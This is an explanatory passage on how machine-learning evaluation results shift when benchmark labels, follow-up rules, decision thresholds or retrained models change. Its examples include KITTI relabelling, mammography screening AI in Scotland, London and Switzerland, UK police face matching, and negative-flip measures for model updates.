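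| Dataset | Objects, old labels | Objects, new labels | RT-DETR, old → new | Grounding DINO, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 (+5.1%) | 38.2 → 42.5 | 34.2 → 43.8 |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 (+8.6%) | 70.3 → 64.2 | 80.0 → 73.8 |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 (+40.0%) | 52.4 → 47.2 | 56.9 → 52.1 |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 (+60.0%) | 78.5 → 27.3 | 29.2 → 39.4 |

On KITTI, RT-DETR lost almost two thirds of its score without any change to the model. It had learned from the old labels to leave out certain cars, and under the new labels those omissions count as misses. Grounding DINO's score rose, probably because many of its supposed false alarms were real objects that the original annotators had not boxed. The scooter example is similar but on a much smaller scale.

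Grounding DINO leads on COCO and Pascal VOC under both the old and new labels, but on KITTI the new labels move it from fourth of six detectors to first. Anyone who chose a detector by its KITTI score would therefore have chosen differently under the new labels. Penquitt and colleagues describe the model rankings as largely stable, which is fair for COCO and Pascal VOC but not for KITTI.

Only part of the 60% increase comes from mistakes in the original labels. Three experts checked a sample and found that the original KITTI labels missed 41.5% of visible objects, while the new ones still missed 11.6%. But the new annotation also counts individual objects inside regions that KITTI's makers had marked "don't care" and inside some groups that COCO's makers had labelled as groups. Under a broad definition, 22,710 objects were missing from KITTI. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects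 at least 40 pixels high whose class was clear to the annotators, 961 remained. Most of the disagreement is therefore about small or doubtful objects, where the right answer depends on the minimum size in the rules.

*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), by a separate team, reports a similar result for KITTI, where relabelling 97 images increased the number of boxes from 566 to 955. Of the 430 added boxes, 425 were for cars, most of them far away, heavily hidden or cut off by the edge of the image.

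### When does a mammogram count as showing cancer?

Breast screening uses a different kind of labelling rule, based on whether the patient later receives a cancer diagnosis. Annotators can't settle the label from the mammogram alone, because the test is partly meant to measure how well radiologists see cancer. Researchers have to decide how long to wait for a diagnosis.

In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) varied this follow-up period using data from VAI.B, a Swedish platform for validating breast-imaging AI. Most of their study is about setting thresholds on the wrong population. The data cover three regions and include 7,790 examinations of women with cancer and 38,509 of healthy women. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was 93%.

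| A cancer case is a woman diagnosed within | Radiologists' measured sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 93% |
| 24 months | 73% |
| 36 months | 54% |
| 48 months | 33% |

The radiologists read these mammograms years earlier, and their decisions are the same in every row. A longer follow-up adds cancers that they did not flag, some of which were probably too small to see or did not yet exist. The same decisions would meet a requirement of "at least 80% sensitivity" with 12 months of follow-up but fall far short of it with 24.

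The follow-up period also affects whether radiologists or AI systems appear to be better. With 12 or 24 months of follow-up, the radiologists outperformed all three AI systems in the study, but with 36 months the systems performed in line with them. Schurz and colleagues conclude that short follow-up favours the radiologists. A likely reason is that a radiologist's suspicion leads to further tests and so to a quick diagnosis. If only the AI system would have flagged a cancer, nobody orders those tests and the diagnosis comes later. Under a 12-month rule, the woman then counts as healthy and the system's correct alarm counts as a false one. Schurz and colleagues think this bias probably explains an earlier review's finding that 94% of AI systems were less accurate than radiologists.

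They recommend 36 months as the shortest period that avoids the bias. This meant they could not use their own examinations from 2019 to 2022, because the cancer registry data did not yet extend far enough. A hospital that adopts the 36-month rule gets a fairer comparison, but it may have replaced its mammography machines or the model by the time it has the results.

### Why rules change in the middle of a project

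Benchmark makers revise their labelling rules between releases, and companies often revise theirs while annotators are still working. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about annotation for automated driving. Their second paper, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), sorts annotation errors into 18 types. It lists the same participants, so the two papers are best treated as one body of evidence.

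In the most common account, annotators meet a case that nobody had foreseen. Participants were unsure whether a construction worker is a pedestrian, and whether to annotate a pedestrian on a scooter as relevant. One team worked with a class list from the United States that had no trams. Teams then revise the rules. One participant from an annotation company described adding a property and sending finished batches back for correction. New regulations and changes in what clients want also lead to revisions.

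Writing longer rules in advance does not reliably prevent later changes. One participant said that annotators shouldn't have to read 140 pages of guidelines, and another said that the more one tries to define edge cases, the more exceptions appear. Rules can also change without anyone deciding to change them. Carmakers' requirements pass through suppliers and may be incomplete or altered by the time they reach annotators. Annotators disagree about what "only visible parts" means, and supervisors sometimes change a label because they interpret the rule differently.

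When the labelling rules change, labels made under the old and new rules end up in the same dataset. Finished batches keep their old labels unless someone pays to redo them, and annotators may continue to work from outdated instructions. Saeeda and colleagues describe current guidelines as version-controlled, but they also list missing version control as a cause of inconsistency. One participant could not trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem.

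If a test set mixes labels made under the old and new rules, it can produce a score that is correct under neither. For example, if annotators apply the new scooter rule to only half of the images in the earlier example, and that half contains 30 riders, of whom the detector reports 8, its sensitivity is 928 out of 1,030, or 90.1%. The detector passes the 90% requirement, although it would fail with 88.2% if the new rule were applied to every image. Under the old rule, it scores 92.0%.

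These interviews can't show how often this happens, because the participants came mostly from a small group of European organisations and the researchers chose them for their expertise. Participants rated rule changes as less critical than ambiguous rules or missing edge cases, which suggests that many see the problem mainly as costly rework.

### Correction or new requirement?

Dataset makers often present revised labels as corrections. *SULAND v2* (2026), a revised dataset for detecting landmines on the ground, is a well-documented example. It keeps the original images, the two classes of mine, and the training and test split. It also records, from a comparison of every box with the earlier labels, whether each was added, removed, tightened or given a corrected class.

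The simplest way to tell a correction from a new requirement is to check whether the old written rules already called for the new label. If they did, the revision is a correction, so the requirement has not changed and the old score was wrong. Labelling a car in plain view that KITTI had missed is an example. If the old rules called for something else, the revision creates a new requirement, and the old score remains right under the old rules. Boxing cars inside KITTI's "don't care" regions is an example, because the dataset's original makers left them out on purpose.

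This test doesn't settle cases that the old rules don't cover, and the interviews suggest that many revisions come from such cases. The 92.0% in the release report doesn't cover scooter riders, although a safety engineer could argue that they were always meant to count, since no one wanted the car to hit them. The maker therefore needs new evidence, even if the revision makes the specification fit its purpose better.

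A team that wants to avoid a full review has a reason to call every revision a correction. A safer policy bases the review on the revision's effect. Someone should review any revision that changes which models pass, or that moves the score by more than its margin above the acceptance threshold, even if the team calls it a correction.

### What versioning can settle

Several of these problems become manageable if a maker records which version of the rules each label follows. DARS, which has had only a preliminary evaluation, includes a field for who owns the rules, how they are versioned and how changes reach annotators. People interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues also recommended linking each batch of data to the version its annotators followed. The training methods of Lin and colleagues require separating the old labels from the new ones, which nobody can do without that link.

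Versioning also lets a maker separate the effect of a new rule from that of a new model. Suppose the maker retrains the hypothetical detector with scooter riders labelled as pedestrians, and the new model detects 918 of the original 1,000 pedestrians and 48 of the 60 riders.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 92.0% | 88.2% |
| Retrained model | 91.8% | 91.1% |

Retraining raised sensitivity by 2.9 points under the new labelling rule and lowered it by 0.2 points under the old one. The 0.2-point loss is a net figure, so the retrained model may miss a larger share of pedestrians that the old model found. The two release reports use different rules, so someone who compares them sees a fall from 92.0% to 91.1% and may conclude that retraining did harm.

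Filling in all four cells requires test labels under both rules. For the scooter rule, one set is enough if annotators record who is on a scooter. For the box rule, they can draw both the visible part and the full extent. This partly supports the decision of the team mentioned earlier to specify a great many classes as a precaution. However, recording more detail makes the instructions more complicated, which one of Saeeda and colleagues' participants blamed for inaccurate labels. The maker also has to write down how the versions relate. Mapillary did not publish the links between its two class lists, so Lin and colleagues had to reconstruct them by checking which old class covered most of the pixels of each new one.

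A version number identifies the text of a rule but not how annotators interpret it. If a new annotation team draws larger "visible part" boxes, the ground truth changes even though the version number stays the same. A maker can detect this by giving the new team some images that the old team has already labelled and comparing the boxes.

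## Why does a threshold stop giving the result it was set for?

A perception component usually outputs a score. A car brakes, or a screening system flags a mammogram, only if the score reaches a decision threshold, which the maker or user chooses. The system applies this threshold to every image, whereas the maker applies the acceptance threshold once, before release, to a model's results on a whole test set.

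Sensitivity and the false positive rate both depend on the decision threshold. If a detector finds 88% of pedestrians and has to find 90%, its maker can retrain it, or lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. Drift can change both rates even if the threshold stays the same, because the detector's scores change.

### When every score rises by the same amount

Suppose a screening model gives healthy women scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for women with cancer are also normally distributed, with mean 2.5 and the same standard deviation. A decision threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the healthy women and 80% of those with cancer. This pair of rates is the model's operating point.

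Now suppose that new image-processing software adds 0.5 to every score. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

$$\text{false positive rate} = 1-\Phi(1.645) = 5.0\% \;\longrightarrow\; 1-\Phi(1.145) = 12.6\%$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = \Phi(2.5-1.645) = 80\% \;\longrightarrow\; \Phi(3.0-1.645) = 91\%$$

The model now meets a requirement of "at least 85% sensitivity" that it used to fail, but it no longer meets a requirement of "at most 6% false positives".

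The model still separates the two groups exactly as well as before. This ability is usually shown with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the curve, only the point on it that the threshold of 1.645 selects. The area under the curve (AUC), used earlier in the mammogram comparison, is Φ(2.5/√2), or 0.96, both before and after the change. An engineer who monitors only the AUC will therefore not notice that the number of false alarms has more than doubled. Raising the threshold to 2.145 would restore the original sensitivity and false positive rate.

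### A software upgrade in Scotland

Researchers in north-east Scotland ran Mia, a commercial system from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 breast screening examinations from April 2016 to March 2019 and compared its results with the screening service's decisions. Kheiron had fixed the decision threshold beforehand at 0.1117, on a scale from 0 to 1. At that threshold, Mia's recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, would have been 47.7%. The service's own rate was 5.0%. Mia still ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, but the threshold was wrong for the machines used there, a Hologic model on which nobody had evaluated Mia.

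Kheiron then received a local calibration set of 16,204 examinations, including 200 women with confirmed cancer, and calculated a new threshold of 0.2938. With this threshold, the recall rate jumped suddenly on four of the five machines. The image files showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software. Mia had not changed, but its monthly recall rate was 8–13% on images from the old software and 24–39% on images from the new. The upgrade did not hurt the radiologists' performance. The first reader's specificity was 95.1% before it and 95.6% after.

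Kheiron therefore set two thresholds, 0.2712 for images from before the upgrade and 0.4319 for images from after it. On examinations kept out of the calibration, these thresholds lowered Mia's recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%. They also lowered its sensitivity, counting only cancers that the service had found, from 98.3% to 91.4%. The first reader recalled 5.4% of the women and found 86.1% of the cancers.

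Although limited to one product in one region, this is a clean example because all five machines were the same model and the researchers could date the change on each upgraded machine. It also shows that users may get little warning, since a hospital might well treat an upgrade to its X-ray equipment as routine maintenance that doesn't affect the AI system's specification.

### Thresholds from 2016 in use in 2023

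*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in live use. The researchers first tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past examinations from five services of Britain's National Health Service, with a separate threshold for each service. The system would have recalled 6.5% of the women, compared with 5.5% for the first human reader, and it found more of the cancers.

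From November 2023 to February 2024, Kelly and colleagues ran the system at two London services in shadow mode, where it processed live images but nobody acted on its outputs. Its thresholds came from data collected around 2016. They wanted the system's recall rate to be at most 2 percentage points above the first reader's. After about two weeks, they saw that the rate was far above that limit and raised the thresholds.

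| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| System, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The adjustment brought service 1 to its target but left service 2 more than 5 points above the first reader. As in Scotland, the ranking had not worsened, with an AUC of 0.98 per breast in both the past and the live data.

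Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes, one of which is again the equipment. In the past data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Hologic model used in Scotland and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. The human readers had also become more specific since 2016, which widened the gap between them and the system. The mix of women changed from week to week, and the period after the adjustment contained a higher share of cancers than the period before. The before-and-after comparison therefore mixes the effect of the new threshold with changes in who came for screening.

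### Three makes of machine in one programme

The Scottish and London systems raised too many alarms. A threshold can also fail by producing too few, which is harder to notice. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested ProFound AI, a commercial system that scores each examination from 0 to 100. They ran it on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used Siemens, Philips and GE machines. They calculated that the best single threshold for the whole programme was 23, then calculated the best threshold for each make of machine. Sensitivity in this study includes cancers diagnosed within a year of a clear result.

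| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all women | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 28 | 74 |
| Flagged at threshold 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity at threshold 23 | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Threshold for this make | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |

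With a single threshold, a manager who looked only at the share of women flagged would worry about the Siemens and GE machines. The Philips machines would seem the least worrying, with 5.0% of women flagged, but the system missed 12 of 35 cancers on them, while radiologists working without AI had missed two.

Separate thresholds reduced the number of flagged women by almost a third and raised overall sensitivity slightly. On the Philips machines, the system detected only four of the 12 missed cancers with the new thresholds. Blum and colleagues think it was trained on too few Philips images, because an executive at its maker listed mostly Siemens, GE and Hologic machines as sources of the training images. They conclude that a programme may have to stop using the AI on some machines.

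The figures for individual makes are based on few cancers. With 35 cases, the 77.1% could plausibly be anything from 60% to 90%. Blum and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same data they used to score them, which tends to overstate performance. Schurz and colleagues' Swedish data also support the general finding, as calibrating on another maker's machines shifted cancer detection by −32% to +33%.

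### How to repair a threshold

Engineers can correct a threshold without retraining the model. The methods differ mainly in how much they need to know about the new cases.

Engineers can reset the threshold without any diagnoses by matching score quantiles. They find the share of old scores that lay below the old threshold and choose a new threshold with the same share of new scores below it. In the invented example, if 1% of the women have cancer, 94.2% of the old scores lie below 1.645 and 94.2% of the new scores lie below 2.145, so the method moves the threshold to 2.145, which is correct. A few thousand recent images are usually enough. With 1,000 women, the measured recall rate is accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points, and with 10,000, to within about half a point. The method assumes that the population of women has not changed. If cancer has become more common, or more women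 are attending for the first time, the method keeps the old recall rate when a different one is needed.

Temperature scaling adjusts the scores themselves, so that a score of 0.8 again means about 80% of such cases are positive. It converts each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), divides by a constant *T*, and converts back. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, while 0.5 remains 0.5. Choosing *T* requires cases with known outcomes. The order of the cases stays the same, so the AUC doesn't change.

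This method corrects a model that is too confident or not confident enough, but it can't undo the shift in the invented example. There, the correct log-odds for a woman with score *s* are

$$2.5\,s - 3.125 + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where π is the share of women with cancer. After the software change, *s* is 0.5 too high, so the formula gives log-odds that are 1.25 too high for every woman. Dividing by *T* cannot subtract a constant. A version with an added constant, called Platt scaling, can, and needs the same kind of data.

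The most direct repair is to set a threshold that gives the desired sensitivity or false positive rate on local cases with known diagnoses, as Kheiron did in Scotland. This method requires the fewest assumptions but the most data, because cancers are rare. Even with three years of examinations from a whole region, Kheiron needed 35 extra cancer cases to set a stable threshold for the upgraded machines. The Scottish researchers doubted that many centres had the expertise or could gather enough data to do this, and suggested using national datasets instead.

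None of these methods helps if the model can no longer tell the groups apart. Ali, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of federated versus centralized learning for mammography classification*, trained a model jointly on scanned film and digital mammograms to classify marked abnormalities as benign or malignant. With a threshold of 0.5 for both, 88% of its alarms on digital images were correct but only 42% of those on film. They attribute this pattern partly to badly calibrated scores and recommend recalibration or a separate threshold for each site. But poor calibration can only be a small part of the problem on film, where the AUC was 0.62. At a threshold that found 90% of the malignant cases on film, 43% of the alarms were correct. Flagging every film image would have been correct almost as often, since 39% of them were malignant.

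### Why a normal recall rate is not enough

A hospital can measure the recall rate in days, but it may wait years to learn which women had cancer. Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate for this reason and called it a proxy. It can be a poor proxy because more than 99% of the women screened are healthy, so their scores almost entirely determine the rate.

Suppose that the new software in the invented example adds 0.5 only to the scores of healthy women, perhaps because it sharpens harmless texture, and leaves the cancers at a mean of 2.5. The recall rate rises, and an engineer restores it by raising the threshold to 2.145. The false positive rate is back at 5%, but sensitivity is now

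$$\Phi(2.5 - 2.145) = 64\%$$

With cancer in 1% of women, the recall rate was 5.8% before the software change and is 5.6% after the repair. This difference is too small to notice, but the system now misses 36% of cancers instead of 20%. The AUC has fallen from 0.96 to 0.92, but calculating it requires diagnoses that the engineer doesn't have.

Confirming sensitivity requires cancer cases. The London trial had 73, including 23 at service 1. If the true sensitivity were 90%, an estimate from 23 cases would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. Kelly and colleagues calculate that reducing this to 5 points would take 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Collecting that many can take so long that a loss of sensitivity goes unnoticed for months.

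A correct alarm also helps a woman only if the radiologists act on it. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a companion study in which panels of readers settled disagreements between the Google system and the first reader. The panels wrongly overruled the system in 93 women with cancer, so the programme's sensitivity was lower than the threshold alone would suggest.

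### What a threshold decides

Choosing a point on the ROC curve means deciding how many false alarms to accept for one more detection, which is not a technical question. With the new thresholds in Scotland, about 16,000 fewer healthy women had a false alarm, but Mia no longer flagged 21 of the cancers it had flagged before. That is roughly 760 false alarms avoided for each cancer no longer flagged.

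Choosing a threshold by formula can hide the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. Blum and colleagues selected their thresholds with the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one and appears neutral between the two. In their data, one percentage point of sensitivity corresponds to 1.3 cancers, and one percentage point of specificity to about 225 healthy women. The index therefore gives one missed cancer the same weight as about 173 false alarms. A screening programme might accept that ratio, but someone should decide on it explicitly.

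### Police face matching in the United Kingdom

British police made such a choice twice within about a month, in opposite directions. They search the Police National Database by comparing a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. Cognitec's software scores how similar each pair of faces is, and a decision threshold determines which photographs officers see as possible matches.

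Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the facial recognition software suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under, according to internal documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The change greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned any possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the next month. In a statement carried by DESIblitz, Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, the council's lead on the database, said the council had reversed it "to best protect the public".

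Laboratory results that the government published in December 2025 show the trade-off between false matches and missed matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match 0.04% of the time for White people, 4.0% for Asian people, and 5.5% for Black people overall, but 9.9% for Black women. At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software found the right person in only 91.9% of searches, compared with 99.9% with no threshold.

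Raising the threshold moved the difference between groups from false matches to missed ones. At 0.9, the software found 98% of Asian people who were in the database, 91% of White people and 87% of Black people. These errors affect different people, since a false match can bring police to an innocent person's door, while a missed match deprives the investigation of a lead.

Nobody outside the police can place their actual setting on this scale, because the council and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what the threshold was. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives only one figure for it, saying that the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. It also says that, in a limited set of circumstances, the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in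 its results. The test photographs were in focus and generally of good quality, and the laboratory warns that the threshold may need tuning where image quality differs. The fall from 56% to 14% is therefore hard to interpret. The lost results may have been mainly false matches, or correct matches from blurred pictures that scored low. The police could only find out which by following up a sample.

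The strongest defence of the lower threshold is that the software doesn't decide anything. The Home Office says a trained operator and then an investigator check every possible match and look for other evidence. A low threshold is reasonable if those checks work, because people can discard a wrong match but can't consider a correct one they never see. The police inspectorate has since found that these checks do not always work. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises Guardian coverage, reports that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, and that officers relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases. The documents seen by Wilding and Boffey record no wrongful arrests from these searches up to November 2025.

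The change of threshold altered who was likely to face suspicion, but it received no outside scrutiny. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner at the ICO, the data-protection regulator, complained that the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

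The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, so the threshold in the specification will have to change. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that an Idemia algorithm intended for a new national service made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981. A rule such as "report matches above 0.8" has no meaning for this software. A specification that limits the false match rate for each group would still apply after the replacement, although someone would have to find a threshold that meets the limit.

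### When the acceptance threshold moves

An acceptance threshold can lose its meaning when the test behind it changes, even if the number in the specification stays the same. In Kelly and colleagues' past data, Google's system had a sensitivity of 91.3% when only cancers found at screening counted, but 54.1% when cancers diagnosed during the following 39 months were included. A hospital that required a sensitivity of at least 85% would accept the system under the first definition and reject it under the second, with the same model and decision thresholds.

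Kelly and colleagues used a relative threshold, requiring the system to be at most 5 points worse than the first reader on the same cases. The first reader's sensitivity over 39 months was only 43.7%, so the system passed easily. A relative threshold is less affected by a revised definition than a fixed one, because the revision changes the results of both the system and the reader, though not always equally. Schurz and colleagues found that a longer follow-up favoured AI systems over radiologists.

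A target set relative to a comparison also moves when the comparison drifts. The system's target was a recall rate at most 2 points above the first reader's. At service 1, the first reader recalled 3.8% of women in the opening weeks and 4.7% after the adjustment, so the system's limit rose from 5.8% to 6.7%. The system's recall rate of 6.7% just met the later limit but would have exceeded the earlier one.

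Public rating schemes change by adding tests. NHTSA, for example, has added four criteria to its original four. An older car's four check marks are still correct, but "meets all of NHTSA's criteria" now means meeting eight.

A maker who revises a test set has to decide whether to change the required score too. If the maker of the invented pedestrian detector updates the test set to the winter mix, the detector's score drops from 0.912 to 0.884, below the required 0.90. The maker could lower the requirement by the same 0.028, to 0.872. This keeps new models comparable with old ones, because a model that would barely have passed the old test barely passes the new one if its performance drops as much at night as this detector's does. But it also allows the car to miss 12.8% of pedestrians instead of 10%.

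The right choice depends on where the 0.90 came from. If engineers derived it from what the car needs in order to stop in time, a darker test set doesn't justify lowering it, and the detector has to improve. If they chose it because the best model at the time could reach it, they can set a new threshold. Many numbers come from a mix of the two. For example, the accuracy that Shahbeigi and colleagues required for lane keeping rests partly on validation results, so it would also have to be reconsidered given new validation data.

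## What does retraining change that an average score hides?

After retraining on scooter riders, the detector found 918 of the 1,000 pedestrians under the old labelling rule, two fewer than before. It may have lost only two pedestrians that the old model found, or it may have lost 82 and gained all 80 that the old model missed. Sensitivity falls from 92.0% to 91.8% in both cases, because it is an average over the whole test set.

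When retraining a model, the maker usually adds new images and may drop old ones or change their labels. Engineers may also choose a different architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers) or change how images are cropped and brightened before the model receives them. Even if they change none of this, training with a different random seed, the number that determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training images, produces a different model.

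### Counting negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the measure that most later work uses. A negative flip is a test case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. For *N* test cases,

$$\text{negative flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of cases with old model right and new model wrong}}{N}$$

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 objects. The old model gets 9,200 right and the new one 9,240.

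| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,080 | 120 | 9,200 |
| Old model wrong | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 9,240 | 760 | 10,000 |

Retraining raises accuracy from 92.0% to 92.4%, and both models meet the 90% requirement. But the new model fails on 120 objects that the old model got right, a negative flip rate of 1.2%. These make up almost one in six of the new model's errors. The new model also gets 160 objects right that the old model got wrong (positive flips), so the net gain is 40 objects. Accuracy would rise by the same amount with 40 positive flips and no negative ones.

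If the 120 objects include 60 of the test set's 100 wheelchair users, the car has become much more dangerous for wheelchair users but still meets the requirement.

For a detector, the measure covers only labelled objects, so it doesn't count a new false alarm on an empty road. Engineers also have to score both models under the same labelling rules. They need the old model itself or a record of its answer to every test case, because a release report that contains only averages is not enough.

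### Why a better model makes new mistakes

Training reduces the average error over the training images, but the usual procedure does not protect the individual cases that an earlier model got right. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks trained on the same photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences are negative flips, meaning images that the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, replacing one network with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images without improving average accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network, with ResNet-152 produced about 3% negative flips.

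Starting from a shared pretrained network does not eliminate negative flips either. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned two networks from the same ImageNet weights to recognise species, 7.8% of test images were negative flips.

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *ELODI*, examined how retraining changes a network's answers to individual images. A network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and outputs the class with the highest logit. Retraining shifts all the logits, which can flip the output to a different class. Zhao and colleagues trained 256 copies of a smaller network, ResNet-18, with different random seeds and found that the logits for a given image were roughly normally distributed across the copies. Images near the boundary between two classes flip easily. Some images far from the boundary also flip because their logits shift a lot, so retraining can change an answer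 even when the old model was confident in it.

Suppose that, for one picture of a pedestrian, the logit for "pedestrian" exceeds the highest other logit by 1 on average across training runs, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. Any single run misclassifies the picture with probability Φ(−1), or 16%. The chance that the old run was right and the new one is wrong is 0.84 × 0.16, or 13%, although neither run is better than the other.

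### Equal scores on one test, different behaviour elsewhere

Models can also score the same on the release test and behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then ran stress tests that used data from changed conditions, scored subgroups separately, or compared pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. Models with the same held-out score diverged on the stress tests in every application they tried, including computer vision and medical imaging.

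With underspecification, one training run may produce a weakness that the next run lacks, and the ordinary test does not reveal the difference. A misleading training set is a different fault. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the marks really did predict cancer in the training data, every retrained version would probably rely on them.

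Suppose a maker tests the old detector on snowy roads, finds that it works, retrains it, and then reruns only the standard test. The earlier snow results are not reliable evidence of how the new model performs on snow, even if both models were trained on the same images. Counting negative flips on the standard test doesn't help, because that test contains no snow.

### Flips and forgetting

Engineers who train a model only on new data often find that it does worse on the old data, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, show how this relates to flips. If the previous model was the best so far on the old data, then

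$$\text{forgetting} = \text{negative flip rate} - \text{positive flip rate}$$

In the example with 10,000 objects, forgetting is 1.2% − 1.6% = −0.4%. By this measure the new model has forgotten nothing, yet it fails on 120 objects that the old model got right. Forgetting is also an average, so a maker who checks only for it can miss these new failures. Ghiani and colleagues found that methods designed to prevent forgetting still left up to 3–6% of malware samples newly misclassified after an update. Their study covered malware detection rather than perception, but the formula holds for any classifier.

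### Training the new model to keep the old one's right answers

Yan and colleagues reduce negative flips by adding a penalty to the usual training loss. Writing *z* for a model's logits on an image, the method, called focal distillation, minimises

$$L_{\text{usual}} + \lambda\sum_{\text{images}}\big[\alpha + \beta\cdot\mathbf{1}(\text{old model right})\big]\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

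The last factor grows as the new model's logits move away from the old model's, and the bracketed term weights that factor for each image. With α = 1 and β = 5, the values that worked best, an image the old model got right has six times the weight of one it got wrong.

When Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 twice on ImageNet, focal distillation cut the negative flip rate, the share of images that the old model classified correctly and the new one got wrong, from 6.44% to 2.35%. The error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. The method's weights have to be chosen carefully, because with β = 20 both the error rate (33.55%) and the negative flip rate (6.94%) were higher than without focal distillation.

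The method did little when the class list grew. After an update from 500 to 1,000 classes, it lowered the flip rate on the original classes only from 8.05% to 7.07%. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, attribute such flips to crowding, since every added class leaves less room between the existing ones. They change the usual loss for an image of class *y* to

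$$-\ln\frac{e^{z_y+\Delta_y}}{\sum_i e^{z_i+\Delta_i}}, \qquad \Delta_i = \begin{cases}0 & \text{for old classes}\\ k & \text{for new classes}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the maker adds the class "delivery robot", with *k* = 1.5. During training, 1.5 is added to the robot logit on every picture of a pedestrian, so the pedestrian logit must be 1.5 higher than the original robot logit just to match the adjusted one. Engineers remove this addition after training, but the extra margin remains. Because this puts the new classes at a disadvantage, Ricci and colleagues also apply focal distillation from two models, the old one and a reference model trained normally on all the classes.

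On ImageNet, again going from 500 to 1,000 classes, the flip rate on the old classes fell from 9.15% to 6.09%. The overall error rate hardly changed, from 32.88% to 32.76%, because the old classes improved while the new ones got worse. The error rate on the old classes fell from 28.40% to 24.68%. Since both halves of the test set are the same size, the error rate on the new classes must have risen from about 37.4% to 40.8%. A maker who added a "delivery robot" class because cars kept hitting robots might not want more errors on new classes in exchange for fewer on old ones.

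### Averaging models

An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs engineers average. For the example pedestrian picture, averaging four runs halves the margin's standard deviation to 0.5. Each ensemble then gets the picture wrong with probability Φ(−2), or 2.3%, and the chance of a negative flip between two ensembles falls from 13% to about 2%. On a picture where the margin averages −1, the same averaging makes both ensembles almost always wrong, so ensembles make wrong answers more repeatable as well as right ones.

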